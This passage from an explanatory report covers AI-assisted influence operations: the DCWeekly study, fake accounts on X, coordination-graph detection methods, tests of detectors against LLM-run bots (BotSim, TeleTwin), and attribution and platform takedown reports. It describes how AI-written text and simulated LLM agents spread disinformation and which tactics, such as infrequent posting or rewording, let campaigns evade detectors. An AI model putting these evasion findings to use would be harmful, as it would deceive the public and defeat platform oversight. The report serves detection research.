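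The researchers measured the breadth of topics using entropy, which is low when one topic dominates and higher when several have similar weight. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this is an average of each article's entropy, so the rise mainly shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site that covered politics, sport and science in separate articles could still score close to zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage became broader.

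To test persuasion, the researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults, 880 of whom they included in the analysis. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. People who read an article from either period agreed with its claim more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site about equally credible in both periods.

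This suggests that the operators could publish more without making the articles noticeably less persuasive. However, the test covered only one subject and could have missed a small difference in persuasiveness between the two sets.

The study also doesn't show how much money AI saved. DCWeekly had no writers to replace, because its operators had been copying articles, which was already very cheap. The model let them translate articles, give them a chosen political slant, and reword them so that a search wouldn't match them to the originals. It also scored articles for importance, which may have helped the operators choose what to publish. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else inside the operation, such as its staff or budget, could have changed when it adopted AI, and there was no similar site without AI for comparison.

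Data from one site can therefore show that a real operation expanded when it adopted a language model, but not that the model caused the whole increase or that other operations would see the same result. Publishing more articles also doesn't mean reaching more readers. The site drew attention with its invented stories and published the rewritten news mostly to make them believable.

### More posts, better posts or more operators?

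DCWeekly's output and Graphika's 2025 review both support the view that AI mainly increases volume. But if cheap text always led to more text, fake accounts on X should also be posting more than they did two years ago.

Pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X appear to be posting less. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compared them in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their number of posts fell by half over the period, while each side had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout, with no major increase. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two in 2024, and more of them stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep.

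This fits the view that AI mainly improves quality and extends the range of languages, but the evidence has gaps. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that works on foreign influence, inferred the use of AI from the posts. It left out throwaway accounts that share only one narrative, where a rise in cheap, high-volume posting might show up. It also excluded accounts that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, so it could have missed some of the most careful operators.

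More polished posts haven't brought most of these accounts an audience. The typical account got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year. They had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post.

DFRLab's *Russia banned Armenian tomatoes. A fake Politico story blamed Europe* (2026) describes a case outside X in which coordinated actors spread a fabricated claim in 18 languages within 29 hours. Machine translation would make that much easier, but translation software older than language models could have produced the text, so the speed alone isn't evidence that the actors used a language model.

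The difference between DCWeekly and the X accounts may be due to the different limits their operators face. People who own a website can publish as many pages as they like, so cheaper text leads to more of it. On X, an operator who posts too often risks losing the accounts. X removed 82% of the fake accounts in the NATO centre's test, though these were commercial spam accounts, not carefully built personas. The risk of removal gives operators a reason to use AI to produce fewer, more believable posts.

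AI may mainly help small actors get started. The one-person Bangladeshi news pipeline did work that would once have needed several writers. The NATO centre's researchers built a system that, without further human work, wrote posts, made pictures and videos, and published them on every platform they tested. €10 could have paid for thousands of images or hundreds of videos.

Governments have little advantage in producing text, because anyone can use an open-weight model. Musser calculated that even a state would rarely save money by training its own model, since a cheaply adapted public one would do nearly as well. A state can still spend more on advertising, staff and established accounts to reach the kind of audience that the Bangladeshi operator apparently lacked.

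## How are coordinated accounts detected, and does AI-written content defeat detection?

Investigators usually find fake-account networks by looking for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. AI-written text defeats methods that search for copied wording and weakens some methods that judge an account by its posts alone. It does less to hide accounts that keep sharing the same links or promoting the same posts. In a 2026 test on Telegram data, the campaigns that mostly escaped detection were those whose channels pushed their message only once a day.

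### From single accounts to groups

The first detectors evaluated one account at a time. Botometer, a tool for Twitter, scores how much an account resembles a bot based on more than 1,000 features, including the account's profile, posts and connections. It was trained on accounts known to belong to bots or humans.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis recount in *TeleTwin* (2026) that researchers turned to studying groups of accounts because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with ones that people run by hand. An account run by a person may show no signs of automation. People are also poor judges of single accounts. In a 2017 test cited in *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), crowdsourced reviewers correctly labelled less than 24% of spam bots that imitated ordinary users.

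Language models made individual fake accounts harder to detect. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, describe 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. The network was involved in cryptocurrency scams, so it was probably commercial. Botometer, which was trained before ChatGPT came out, scored most of the accounts as human-like. But Yang and Menczer point out that the accounts often linked to the same websites, used similar hashtags, and replied to and retweeted each other, so they stood out as a group.

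### Building a coordination graph

A coordination graph is a map that links accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general way to build one, and many researchers still use a version of it:

1. List what each account shared. The items can be links, hashtags or other people's posts.
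2. Give rare items more weight, because two accounts are unlikely to pick the same obscure website by accident.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
5. Extract the clusters, which are the groups of accounts that are still connected.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use these formulas for the second and third steps:

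weight of an item = ln(1 + N / n)

similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

N is the number of accounts in the data, and n is the number that shared the item. Each account has a list with one value per item, which is the number of times the account shared the item multiplied by the item's weight. A · B is found by multiplying the two accounts' values for each item and adding up the results. |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared values. Dividing A · B by |A| times |B| gives the cosine similarity, which is 0 if the two accounts shared none of the same items and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions.

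This invented example uses three accounts from a set of 1,000. The last three columns show how often each account shared the item.

| Item | Accounts that shared it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline story | 500 | 1.10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Local story | 100 | 2.40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Obscure website | 10 | 4.62 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A's values are 3.30, 0 and 9.23, and B's are 1.10, 2.40 and 9.23. A · B is 3.30 × 1.10 + 0 × 2.40 + 9.23 × 9.23, or about 88.8. Since |A| is 9.80 and |B| is 9.60, their similarity is 88.8 / (9.80 × 9.60) = 0.94.

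| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| A and C | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| B and C | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Without the weights, A seems as close to C as to B, because A and C both shared the headline story three times. But half the accounts shared that story, so sharing it is weak evidence that A and C are connected. If the researcher keeps only links above 0.9, A and B stay connected and C drops out.

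Pacheco and colleagues used this method to study tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. They left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets, linked accounts that retweeted the same posts and kept the strongest 0.5% of the links. They found two groups, one spreading messages that supported the organisation and the other spreading attacks on it. A stricter cut-off would have caught fewer innocent users but missed more coordinated ones. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to TikTok and found a cluster of accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags.

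The graph shows which accounts act alike. It doesn't show who runs them or whether a state is involved.

### Similarity by chance

Giving rare items more weight doesn't fully prevent accounts from looking similar by chance. People who post constantly use so many popular hashtags that they resemble each other. When Silva and colleagues simulated random sharing, the typical similarity between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used hashtags ten times to over 0.9 when each had used them 500 times. A fixed similarity cut-off would therefore flag many pairs of busy users.

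Their solution is a null model, a simulation of what the data would look like without coordination. It keeps each account's level of activity and, on average, each item's popularity, but randomises who shared what. For each pair of activity levels, the researchers drew 100,000 random similarities and calculated:

p = (1 + number of random similarities at least as high as the real one) / (1 + 100,000)

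A small p means that chance would rarely produce such a close match. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p below 0.01, which is suspicious, but the more active pair had a p above 0.9, which means that a random pair of equally active accounts would usually have been more alike.

Silva and colleagues then combined the evidence from retweets, hashtags and links, and tested the method on nine operations that Twitter had attributed to states. They compared the accounts in each operation with control accounts, which belonged to ordinary users who had posted about the same topics at the same time. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen account from the operation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

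The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores varied widely. It scored 1.00 on a Venezuelan operation, 0.97 on the Cuban one and 0.34 on one of the Iranian ones. A score below 0.5 means the ordinary users looked more coordinated than the operation. The method also needs accounts that share a lot. Only about half of the operations' accounts were active enough to test, so the results don't cover the rest.

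### Links, timing and posting software

Researchers can add timing to the graph by linking accounts only if they posted the same web address within a short period. But speed alone is weak evidence of coordination. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected more than a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, most of which they had no reason to think were working together. About a tenth of the forwards between these channels came within roughly two minutes of the original post.

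The software behind a post can also give a network away. Tweets used to carry the name of the app that had posted them. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, used these names to study 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. (An API is an interface that lets outside software post to a platform.)

Pote and colleagues found 48 apps whose names consisted of "erased" and a string of digits. The apps turned up in 12 campaigns, from Mexico to Serbia, and some served several campaigns at once. They suspect that a company rented the apps out to different clients, but they couldn't check because the apps no longer work. Other operators gave their apps misleading names. One called its app "Twitter for I phone 0", and another copied the name of a popular app but replaced an O with the identical-looking Greek letter.

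In one Russian network, five apps posted through 12 accounts, which retweeted both real newspapers and fake local ones. Activity from four of the apps rose and fell together hour by hour, with a correlation of about 0.75. This is good evidence of a single operator, because separate users would have little reason to keep the same hours.

A shared tool can also make unrelated operations look connected. Russian and Venezuelan accounts ended up in the same cluster because both used Twibble.io, a commercial service that posts articles automatically, but the two operations may have had nothing else in common.

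Pote and colleagues then tested how much the app names help, using 26 campaigns with control accounts. With five other signals (hashtags, links, retweeted users, retweeted posts and posting times), the median AUC was 0.56. Adding the apps improved detection in every campaign except the Cuban one, but the median rose only to 0.64, which is still weak. This score isn't comparable with Silva and colleagues' 0.75, because the test used a different method and included some very small operations, one with only four known accounts. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on recent posts, since X has removed the app names from the data it gives researchers.

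### Learning from sequences of actions

Another approach goes back to single accounts but looks at what they do instead of what they write. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users from 2015 to 2018, including 99 that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency.

The researchers described each user by a "policy", the probability that the user takes each possible action in a given situation. The actions include starting a thread, commenting on one and replying to another comment. The situation depends on how others have recently responded to the user. The simplest version estimates these probabilities by counting. If a user received a reply 20 times and answered twice, the estimated chance of answering in that situation is 10%. Other versions train a model to imitate the user's choices.

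They then trained one classifier on the policies and another on the text of the same users' posts, and scored both by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of trolls the classifier finds, and the macro version gives the 99 trolls as much weight as the thousands of ordinary users.

| Data used | Best behavioural classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First three actions | 91.4% | 74.2% |
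| First 50 actions | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| Full history | 94.9% | 91.2% |

With an account's full history, behaviour identified trolls only slightly better than text did. Its advantage was large early in the history, because trolls often began by starting several threads in a row, while most newcomers replied to existing ones. Trolls were also about twice as likely to post again within a minute (25.2% of the time, against 12.8%) and more likely to stop posting for over three days.

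This suggests that investigators could catch some accounts before they do much damage. But most of these trolls broadcast messages and rarely replied to anyone. Eighteen of the 99 behaved more like ordinary users, and the classifiers consistently missed three accounts that mainly replied to people. An AI agent that holds conversations, like the MEK-linked one, would probably resemble those three more than the typical troll.

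Hijacked accounts are another weakness. In simulations where a troll took over an account after the first 10% of its history, the behavioural classifier scored 90.1% and the text classifier 88.1%. When the takeover came halfway through the history, the two scored about the same.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can classify nearly every account correctly and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because real accounts far outnumber fake ones. If a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 10,000 of them fake, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the fake accounts and 95% of the real ones, it will flag 9,500 fake accounts and 49,500 real ones. About 84% of the flagged accounts will be real.

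| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Real accounts | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags, or 16%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags 5% of real users, but there are 99 times as many real users as fakes. For even half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of real users.

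In a test with equal numbers of real and fake accounts, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Published tests can therefore make a detector look more useful than it would be on a whole platform. After Silva and colleagues removed inactive accounts, they had 4,937 accounts from operations and 5,035 controls, a far more even split than on a real platform.

Few detectors are as good as the one in this example. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) tested several older open-weight language models on TwiBot-20, a standard set of Twitter accounts, and reported about 67% accuracy in picking out bots. Newer models may do better.

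Investigators can increase the share of flags that are correct by narrowing the search. If they started from a suspicious website and found 20,000 accounts that promote it, 8,000 of them fake, the 95% detector would flag 7,600 fakes and only 600 real users, so about 93% of its flags would be correct. Two Six Technologies looked only for accounts that sometimes shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content, and reported that 86% of its models' flags were correct on average.

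### Activists, fans and other real groups

Many of the real users whom a detector flags belong to groups whose members have good reasons to act alike. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, note that viral trends, strong emotions and a shared identity can lead people to act in sync without agreeing on a plan. They called the accounts they studied from Britain's 2019 election "coordinated" but not "inauthentic", because they couldn't tell from the data whether the accounts were genuine.

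Giving rare items more weight protects groups that share popular items better than groups that share obscure ones. If a million fans share a singer's new video, it hardly affects their similarity because it is so common. But if twenty residents campaigning against a new road all share the same little-known petition, they look just like accounts A and B in the example. The null model doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't account for shared interests.

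Comparing suspected accounts with ordinary users who discuss the same subjects can prevent mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported that operations from thirteen states deliberately worked together on Twitter. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, re-examined some of these claims using control accounts and found no statistically significant sign of coordination between any pair of countries they tested. They had controls for only some of the operations, so the result doesn't rule out cooperation elsewhere, but it removes much of the support for the original claim.

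### Can detectors still recognise the text?

Qiao and colleagues created BotSim to test how well existing methods detect bots that use language models. They collected posts by 1,907 real Reddit users from six news communities and added 1,000 simulated bots run by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about subjects such as the war in Ukraine while hiding it among ordinary comments. Their profiles and activity levels were modeled on those of real users, but the bots never posted on Reddit itself.

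The researchers trained and tested each method on separate parts of the BotSim data, and did the same with TwiBot-20, which predates ChatGPT.

| Method | What it uses | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on BotSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Nguyen's text method | Posts | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa with a neural network | Posts and profile data | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| AdaBoost | Profile and activity data | 85.7% | 77.5% |
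| BotRGCN | Posts, profile data and interactions | 86.8% | 89.9% |

The text method was less accurate than simply labeling every account human, which would be right about 66% of the time. BotRGCN, which also considers who interacts with whom, did best. But the simulation made its task easier. The real users' comments were all written before the bots existed, so no human ever replied to a bot, and the lack of such replies separated the two groups. As the researchers reversed more of the interactions to imitate human replies, the graph methods' accuracy first fell and then recovered.

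A text classifier trained on the same BotSim data did much better in *CSC* (2026), a study of a newer detector, reaching an F1 score of 99.4%. So the bots' writing did differ from the humans', and the older method had missed the difference. But one model wrote all the bots' posts, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to that model. It might do worse if an operator used a different model, or several.

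In the same study, the researchers tested the effect of more human text by taking bots from another dataset and replacing their posts with ones written by people. The text detector's performance changed sharply. The detector that used the accounts' connections stayed stable, partly because the researchers had left those connections unchanged.

AI-written text is harder to detect outside the laboratory. Yang and Menczer found that the best detectors then available couldn't tell the ChatGPT botnet's posts from human posts. These detectors usually judge one message at a time, and a short post gives them little text to analyze. Antonakaki and Ioannidis add that detectors have limited reliability when posts are in several languages, as they are in many state operations.

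AI-written posts are easier to detect with known examples of the model's writing. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had one model imitate real Telegram channels, and a simple classifier separated its posts from the channels' own with an AUC of 0.96 in both English and Russian. But they had thousands of posts they knew came from that model, which investigators rarely have.

Even a perfect detector of AI text wouldn't identify fake accounts. Many honest people use language models to translate or polish their posts, while some fake accounts post text that a person wrote or copied.

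### Do AI agents coordinate differently?

AI agents that decide for themselves what to post and share might avoid the patterns that coordination graphs detect. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how such agents behave on a simulated platform similar to X. Ten agents had the task of promoting a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 agents that played ordinary users. All 50 ran on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B.

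In the first version, the campaign agents were told only their goal. In the second they were also told who their teammates were, and in the third they met regularly to agree on a strategy.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the posts they reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the text they wrote | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
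| Share of reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |

The first row uses the same cosine measure as the worked example. Campaign agents scored well above ordinary agents even when they weren't told who their teammates were. A shared goal was enough to produce a pattern like those in real campaigns.

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates works almost as well as planning together. They write that the agents received no coordination guidelines, but their appendix describes the prompt that names the teammates as including "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the rise from 82% to 96% may therefore be due to those instructions, which makes the conclusion less secure.

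The result is mildly encouraging for detection, because automation didn't remove the traces of coordination. But the agents were trying to spread a hashtag, not to stay hidden, and each version ran only three times. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) found that simulated networks of this kind differ from both real bots and humans in their language and connections. The simulation also fits the difficulty of telling activists from coordinated accounts, since people who share a goal may converge similarly without direction.

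### TeleTwin's hidden campaigns

Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a more demanding test by adding campaigns they had written with a language model to real messages from the summer of 2025 about the wars in Gaza and Iran. Because they had made the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels a detector should find. The campaigns used invented stories, such as one about a fictitious relief group diverting aid, and the researchers never posted them on Telegram.

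Most campaigns had ten channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus four that pushed the story. In the quietest campaigns, only one post a day pushed it. The table gives each detector's AUC under favourable and unfavourable conditions.

| What the detector compares | Where it worked | Where it struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: perfect | Reworded posts: 0.36 to 0.53 |
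| Posting times | Within five minutes: 0.95 to 0.97 | Spread over six hours: 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Links | Same link in every post: perfect | No links: no useful signal |
| Similar wording | Reworded stories with distinctive names: 0.86 to 0.93 | Vague stories without such names: 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One campaign post a day: 0.87 to 0.94 |

The last detector compares the meanings of posts by turning each one into a list of numbers, so that a Russian sentence and its English translation get similar lists. It found every campaign with four posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Rewording and translation therefore don't hide a campaign that repeats its message often enough.

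The good scores for the quiet campaigns are misleading for the same reason as in the base-rate example. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, because many real channels resembled each other more closely than the campaign channels did. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign to detect, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels, or roughly 30 real channels for every eight from the campaign.

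The detector wrongly flagged 30% of real channels that offered alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. There were just eight Israeli channels, so the exact percentages mean little. The differences probably arose because some channels mostly relay the same few sources. A platform that automatically removed every channel this detector flagged would silence some political communities far more than others.

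Another test placed campaigns in a fully simulated version of Telegram, where a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well as the campaigns'. Every detector failed, and even the one that compared meanings scored only about 0.6. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones, so the campaigns no longer stood out. The campaign channels also published more cover posts than in the first test, which made them harder to find.

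Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that this could happen as more real users write with AI. The danger is plausible, but the simulation probably exaggerates it because one model wrote for all the channels, whereas real users choose among many models and have different things to say.

In the simulation, the detector also flagged several of the ordinary channels that had repeated a campaign's story after seeing it. A detector can therefore mistake people whom a campaign has persuaded for part of the campaign.

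### Signals that survive rewording

Some signals don't depend on wording, such as which posts an account reshares, which websites it links to, what software it uses and whom it interacts with. Platforms can also see registration and login records, which better writing doesn't change.

Operators can also change how their accounts behave, but this often makes them less effective. To push a post up a ranking, many accounts have to react to it, usually while it is still recent. A coordination graph records those shared reactions. If the accounts react to different posts or spread their activity over days, they are harder to link but boost each post less. Operations that depend on fake engagement are therefore likely to remain easier to detect than those that rely on conversation. A persona that slowly wins the trust of a small group doesn't need other accounts to promote the same posts, so it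 may leave little shared activity for a graph to record.

Timing seems to be getting less useful for detecting coordinated accounts. Two Six Technologies found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X now post more slowly than in 2024. The finding covers only accounts its models detected, so the true change may be larger.

### Learning from what platforms already caught

Most of the data for training and testing these methods comes from networks that platforms had already removed. If a platform found those networks because they copied text or shared links, a detector trained on them will learn to detect the same signs. It may score well on similar networks while missing those that work differently. Nobody knows how many fake accounts go undetected, so a detector's success rate on known accounts doesn't measure its success rate on all fake accounts.

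The known accounts are also a narrow sample. Reddit named 944 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, but 797 had no visible activity when Schneider and colleagues collected the data. They then removed accounts with too few interactions, which left 99 in their study. Both these accounts and the Twitter operations that Pote and colleagues studied were active years before ChatGPT.

Some labels may also be wrong. Schneider and colleagues read the posts of the three trolls that their classifiers kept missing and found no clear sign of state propaganda. Reddit may have flagged these accounts by mistake, or it may have had evidence that outsiders can't see, such as internet addresses. The accounts could also have been the operators' personal ones. A control group of supposedly ordinary users may likewise contain fakes that the platform never found, and a detector that correctly flags one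 is marked as making an error.

Hidden campaigns like TeleTwin's avoid this problem because the researchers know the correct answer. But they contain only the tactics the researchers thought of, and TeleTwin's channels had just two weeks of history. Real operators may spend months building up an account before they use it.

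## What do transparency reports reveal, and how is an operation traced to a state?

Attribution is a judgment, with a stated degree of confidence, about who runs or pays for an operation. Investigators usually first establish that accounts act together, then look for signs that one operator runs them, and then work out which country the operator is in. They can say whether a government directs or pays for the work only after these steps. Many published cases don't reach a conclusion about government involvement, but politicians and journalists often treat them as if they did.

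### The attribution ladder

| Step | Typical evidence | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts act together | Shared links, hashtags, targets or timing | Anyone with enough public data |
| One operator runs them | Shared devices, internet addresses and logins, or shared website records | Mostly the platform, though some website records are public |
| The operator is in a certain country | Login locations, payments, working hours, language | Platforms and payment companies, while outsiders see only posting times and language |
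| A government directs or pays | Contracts, leaked documents, indictments, admissions | Police, courts and intelligence services, and everyone else if someone publishes it |

The coordination graphs in the previous section can show that accounts work together, but not who runs them. Even an investigator who correctly identifies the operator can blame the wrong state, because the operator may work for more than one. The EEAS found a network of X accounts that amplified both Operation Overload, which makes pro-Russian fake news videos, and the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage. The accounts most likely belong to a vendor that was hired by both.

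Shared content is weaker evidence, because anyone can copy a picture. An X account in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had also used. OpenAI judged that this was not enough to link the two.

Outsiders sometimes have more success tracing websites than accounts. About a dozen seemingly independent news sites, together known as Falsos Amigos, used AI to rewrite stories from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The group's central domain was registered to a state-owned company that CGTN and its parent network had set up, so the link to the state could be found without login data.

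Working hours and language can narrow down the possible countries but rarely identify one. The PRISONBREAK accounts were busiest from about 9:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. Tehran time. In summer, that is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Israel, but also in Moscow, Istanbul and Riyadh. Two groups of OpenAI users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which people also use in Singapore, and VPNs hid their locations. OpenAI therefore said only that the accounts "likely" originated in China.

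Investigators can be certain where accounts are run from and still not know who ordered the work. TikTok traced thousands of the accounts in Romania's election to Turkey but never learned who had ordered the comments. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes influence operations that hire freelancers and contractors across borders, so this problem is probably growing.

The last step in tracing an operation to a state usually depends on documents. Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of Western newspapers, is one of the best-attributed cases. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of its internet domains. An FBI agent's affidavit quoted the contractors' internal plans and notes of meetings with officials of Russia's presidential administration. It alleged that Sergey Kiriyenko, who also reportedly oversaw the news on Yandex, directed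 the work. No court has tried these allegations, but outsiders could compare the records quoted in the affidavit with a separate leak from one of the contractors, which is much more evidence than most attributions offer.

Careful investigators state their confidence in each step of an attribution separately. OpenAI suggested a likely kind of employer for the "Data Center Bandwagon" users but not for the "Tech and Tariffs" users. Attributions can also change. In its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Meta updated its attribution of a long-running Iranian operation, linking it to a group called Endless Mayfly.

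### How much does the EU attribute to Russia and China?

In its March 2026 report, EEAS counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation during 2025. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China, and left 65% unattributed. The underlying counts appear to be 157 for Russia, 31 for China, four for both and 348 for neither, which add up to 540. (By those counts the unattributed share is 64%, so the published figure is a point too high.)

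EEAS saw signs that the unattributed incidents were coordinated with Russian or Chinese networks, so the 65% doesn't mean that other countries ran two-thirds of the operations. But those signs are evidence for the first step of the ladder, or perhaps the second. Adding the 348 unattributed incidents to the Russian and Chinese totals would treat the signs as proof of the fourth step.

EEAS has the same difficulty with its map of the 3,000 most active channels. It classes 2.5% as official state channels, 7% as state-controlled outlets, 4.5% as "state-linked" and 86% as "state-aligned". The operator of a state-aligned channel could be an intelligence service, a paid contractor or someone who simply agrees with Moscow.

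The 29% figure also isn't Russia's share of the world's influence operations. EEAS concentrates on Russia and China, doesn't monitor every region or language, and warns that its data is not representative. An American or Israeli operation would probably not appear in the data. X accounted for 88% of the content EEAS recorded, partly because, according to EEAS, X's data is easier to get than that of other platforms.

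### What each company publishes

Company reports are hard to add together because each company counts what it can remove or observe. Meta and TikTok remove accounts, Google removes YouTube channels and keeps websites out of Google News, and AI companies ban customers. Microsoft mainly describes operations it tracks on other companies' services.

| Company | What it counts | How often it reports | Does it name the actor? | Data for outsiders | Change in 2025–26 |
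|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Networks, and the accounts and pages in them | Twice a year | Usually a country, sometimes a company or known group | Technical indicators on GitHub, and an archive for approved researchers | Quarterly reports ended in May 2025 |
| Google | YouTube channels, blogs, domains and advertising accounts per campaign | Quarterly | A country for about half of campaigns, rarely an organisation | No list of channels | New name for the bulletin in 2026 |
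| TikTok | Accounts and followers per network | Monthly, with extra election updates | Usually where the network ran from, seldom the client | No list of accounts | Raised its Romanian total to more than 27,000 accounts in January 2025 |
| X | Accounts in a single announcement | No regular report on influence operations | "Suspected Chinese" | A few screenshots | First public takedown in years, in August 2026 |
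| Microsoft | Operations it follows, not removals | An annual report and occasional case studies | Yes, often by code name | Some technical indicators | Its 2025 annual report counted AI-made content from hostile states |
| OpenAI | Operations, often without the number of accounts | Several times a year | A likely country, sometimes a type of employer | Screenshots and examples | Published reports on single campaigns in 2026 |
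| Anthropic | Cases, with the number of accounts for some | Irregularly | Sometimes a company or movement, with a confidence level | Descriptions of cases | Named a company in 2026, after a 2025 case with unknown clients |

Some of the labels in these reports need explaining. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number for a group that it can recognise but has not fully identified, such as Storm-1516, another name for the CopyCop operation. The name alone doesn't attribute the group to a state. The "H2 2026" label on Meta's report refers to when it was published. The report came out in August and mostly covers the first half of the year.

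Google's wording is the easiest to misunderstand, because its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists campaigns as "linked to" a country, which need not mean its government. One campaign linked to the United States supported one American party against another, and one linked to Denmark praised the EU and criticised Russia and the United States. The entries don't mention either country's government. Google named no country in nearly half of the 94 entries from April and May, even when the channels praised a particular government.

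Meta shares the most with outsiders. Approved researchers can use an archive in the Meta Content Library to study networks the company has removed, according to disinfocode.eu, the website for the EU's code on disinformation. Meta chooses what goes into the archive, so researchers can check its account of an operation it found but learn little about the ones it missed.

### Why takedown totals don't measure prevalence

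The number of accounts that a platform removes depends on how many exist and on how hard it looks:

accounts removed = fake accounts present × share found

Suppose a platform has 10,000 fake accounts and finds 20% of them, so it removes 2,000. A year later it has only 5,000 but finds 60%, so it removes 3,000. Removals have risen by half while the number of fake accounts has halved. Outsiders see only the number of removals, and can't work out from it how many fake accounts there were or what share the platform found.

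The number of YouTube channels Google removed varied too much during 2025 to reflect the amount of manipulation on the platform. Google removed 23,267 channels in the first quarter, according to Neowin's *Google TAG deleted 23,000+ YouTube channels in January, February, March*, and PPC Land counted about 9,800 in the second and over 18,500 in the third. A single investigation can change the total substantially. Google removed 1,763 channels from a long-running Chinese network in April 2026 and 5,090 in May. The network may have grown, or Google may just have removed a larger batch.

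Totals also depend on how a company classifies what it removes. Meta's August report describes about 575,000 accounts that someone mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they had aged. Meta put them in its chapter on fraud. If it had counted them as influence operations, they would have far outnumbered all the other accounts in that category, even though nobody had yet used most of them. Meta also says it has taken down more than 200 networks since 2017, but that figure includes cyber espionage and groups that file mass complaints.

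Meta measures the prevalence of some other problems, such as nudity and bullying, by having reviewers label samples of content. These estimates depend on the reviewers, and several rates in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) rose largely because the company had changed how it trained them. Labeling samples would work badly for influence operations, since a reviewer who sees one post about electricity prices can't tell whether its author is a parent in Ohio or a contractor in China.

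Investigators also look hardest where they expect trouble. According to the EEAS, TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 fake accounts around Moldova's election in September 2025. That count is useful evidence about Moldova, but it can't be meaningfully compared with the count for a country where nobody looked.

### X's 200,000 Chinese accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts involved in influence operations" and found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). About 200 of these had posted about AI and energy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate". Their posts blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and included cartoons of the centres' owners getting rich.

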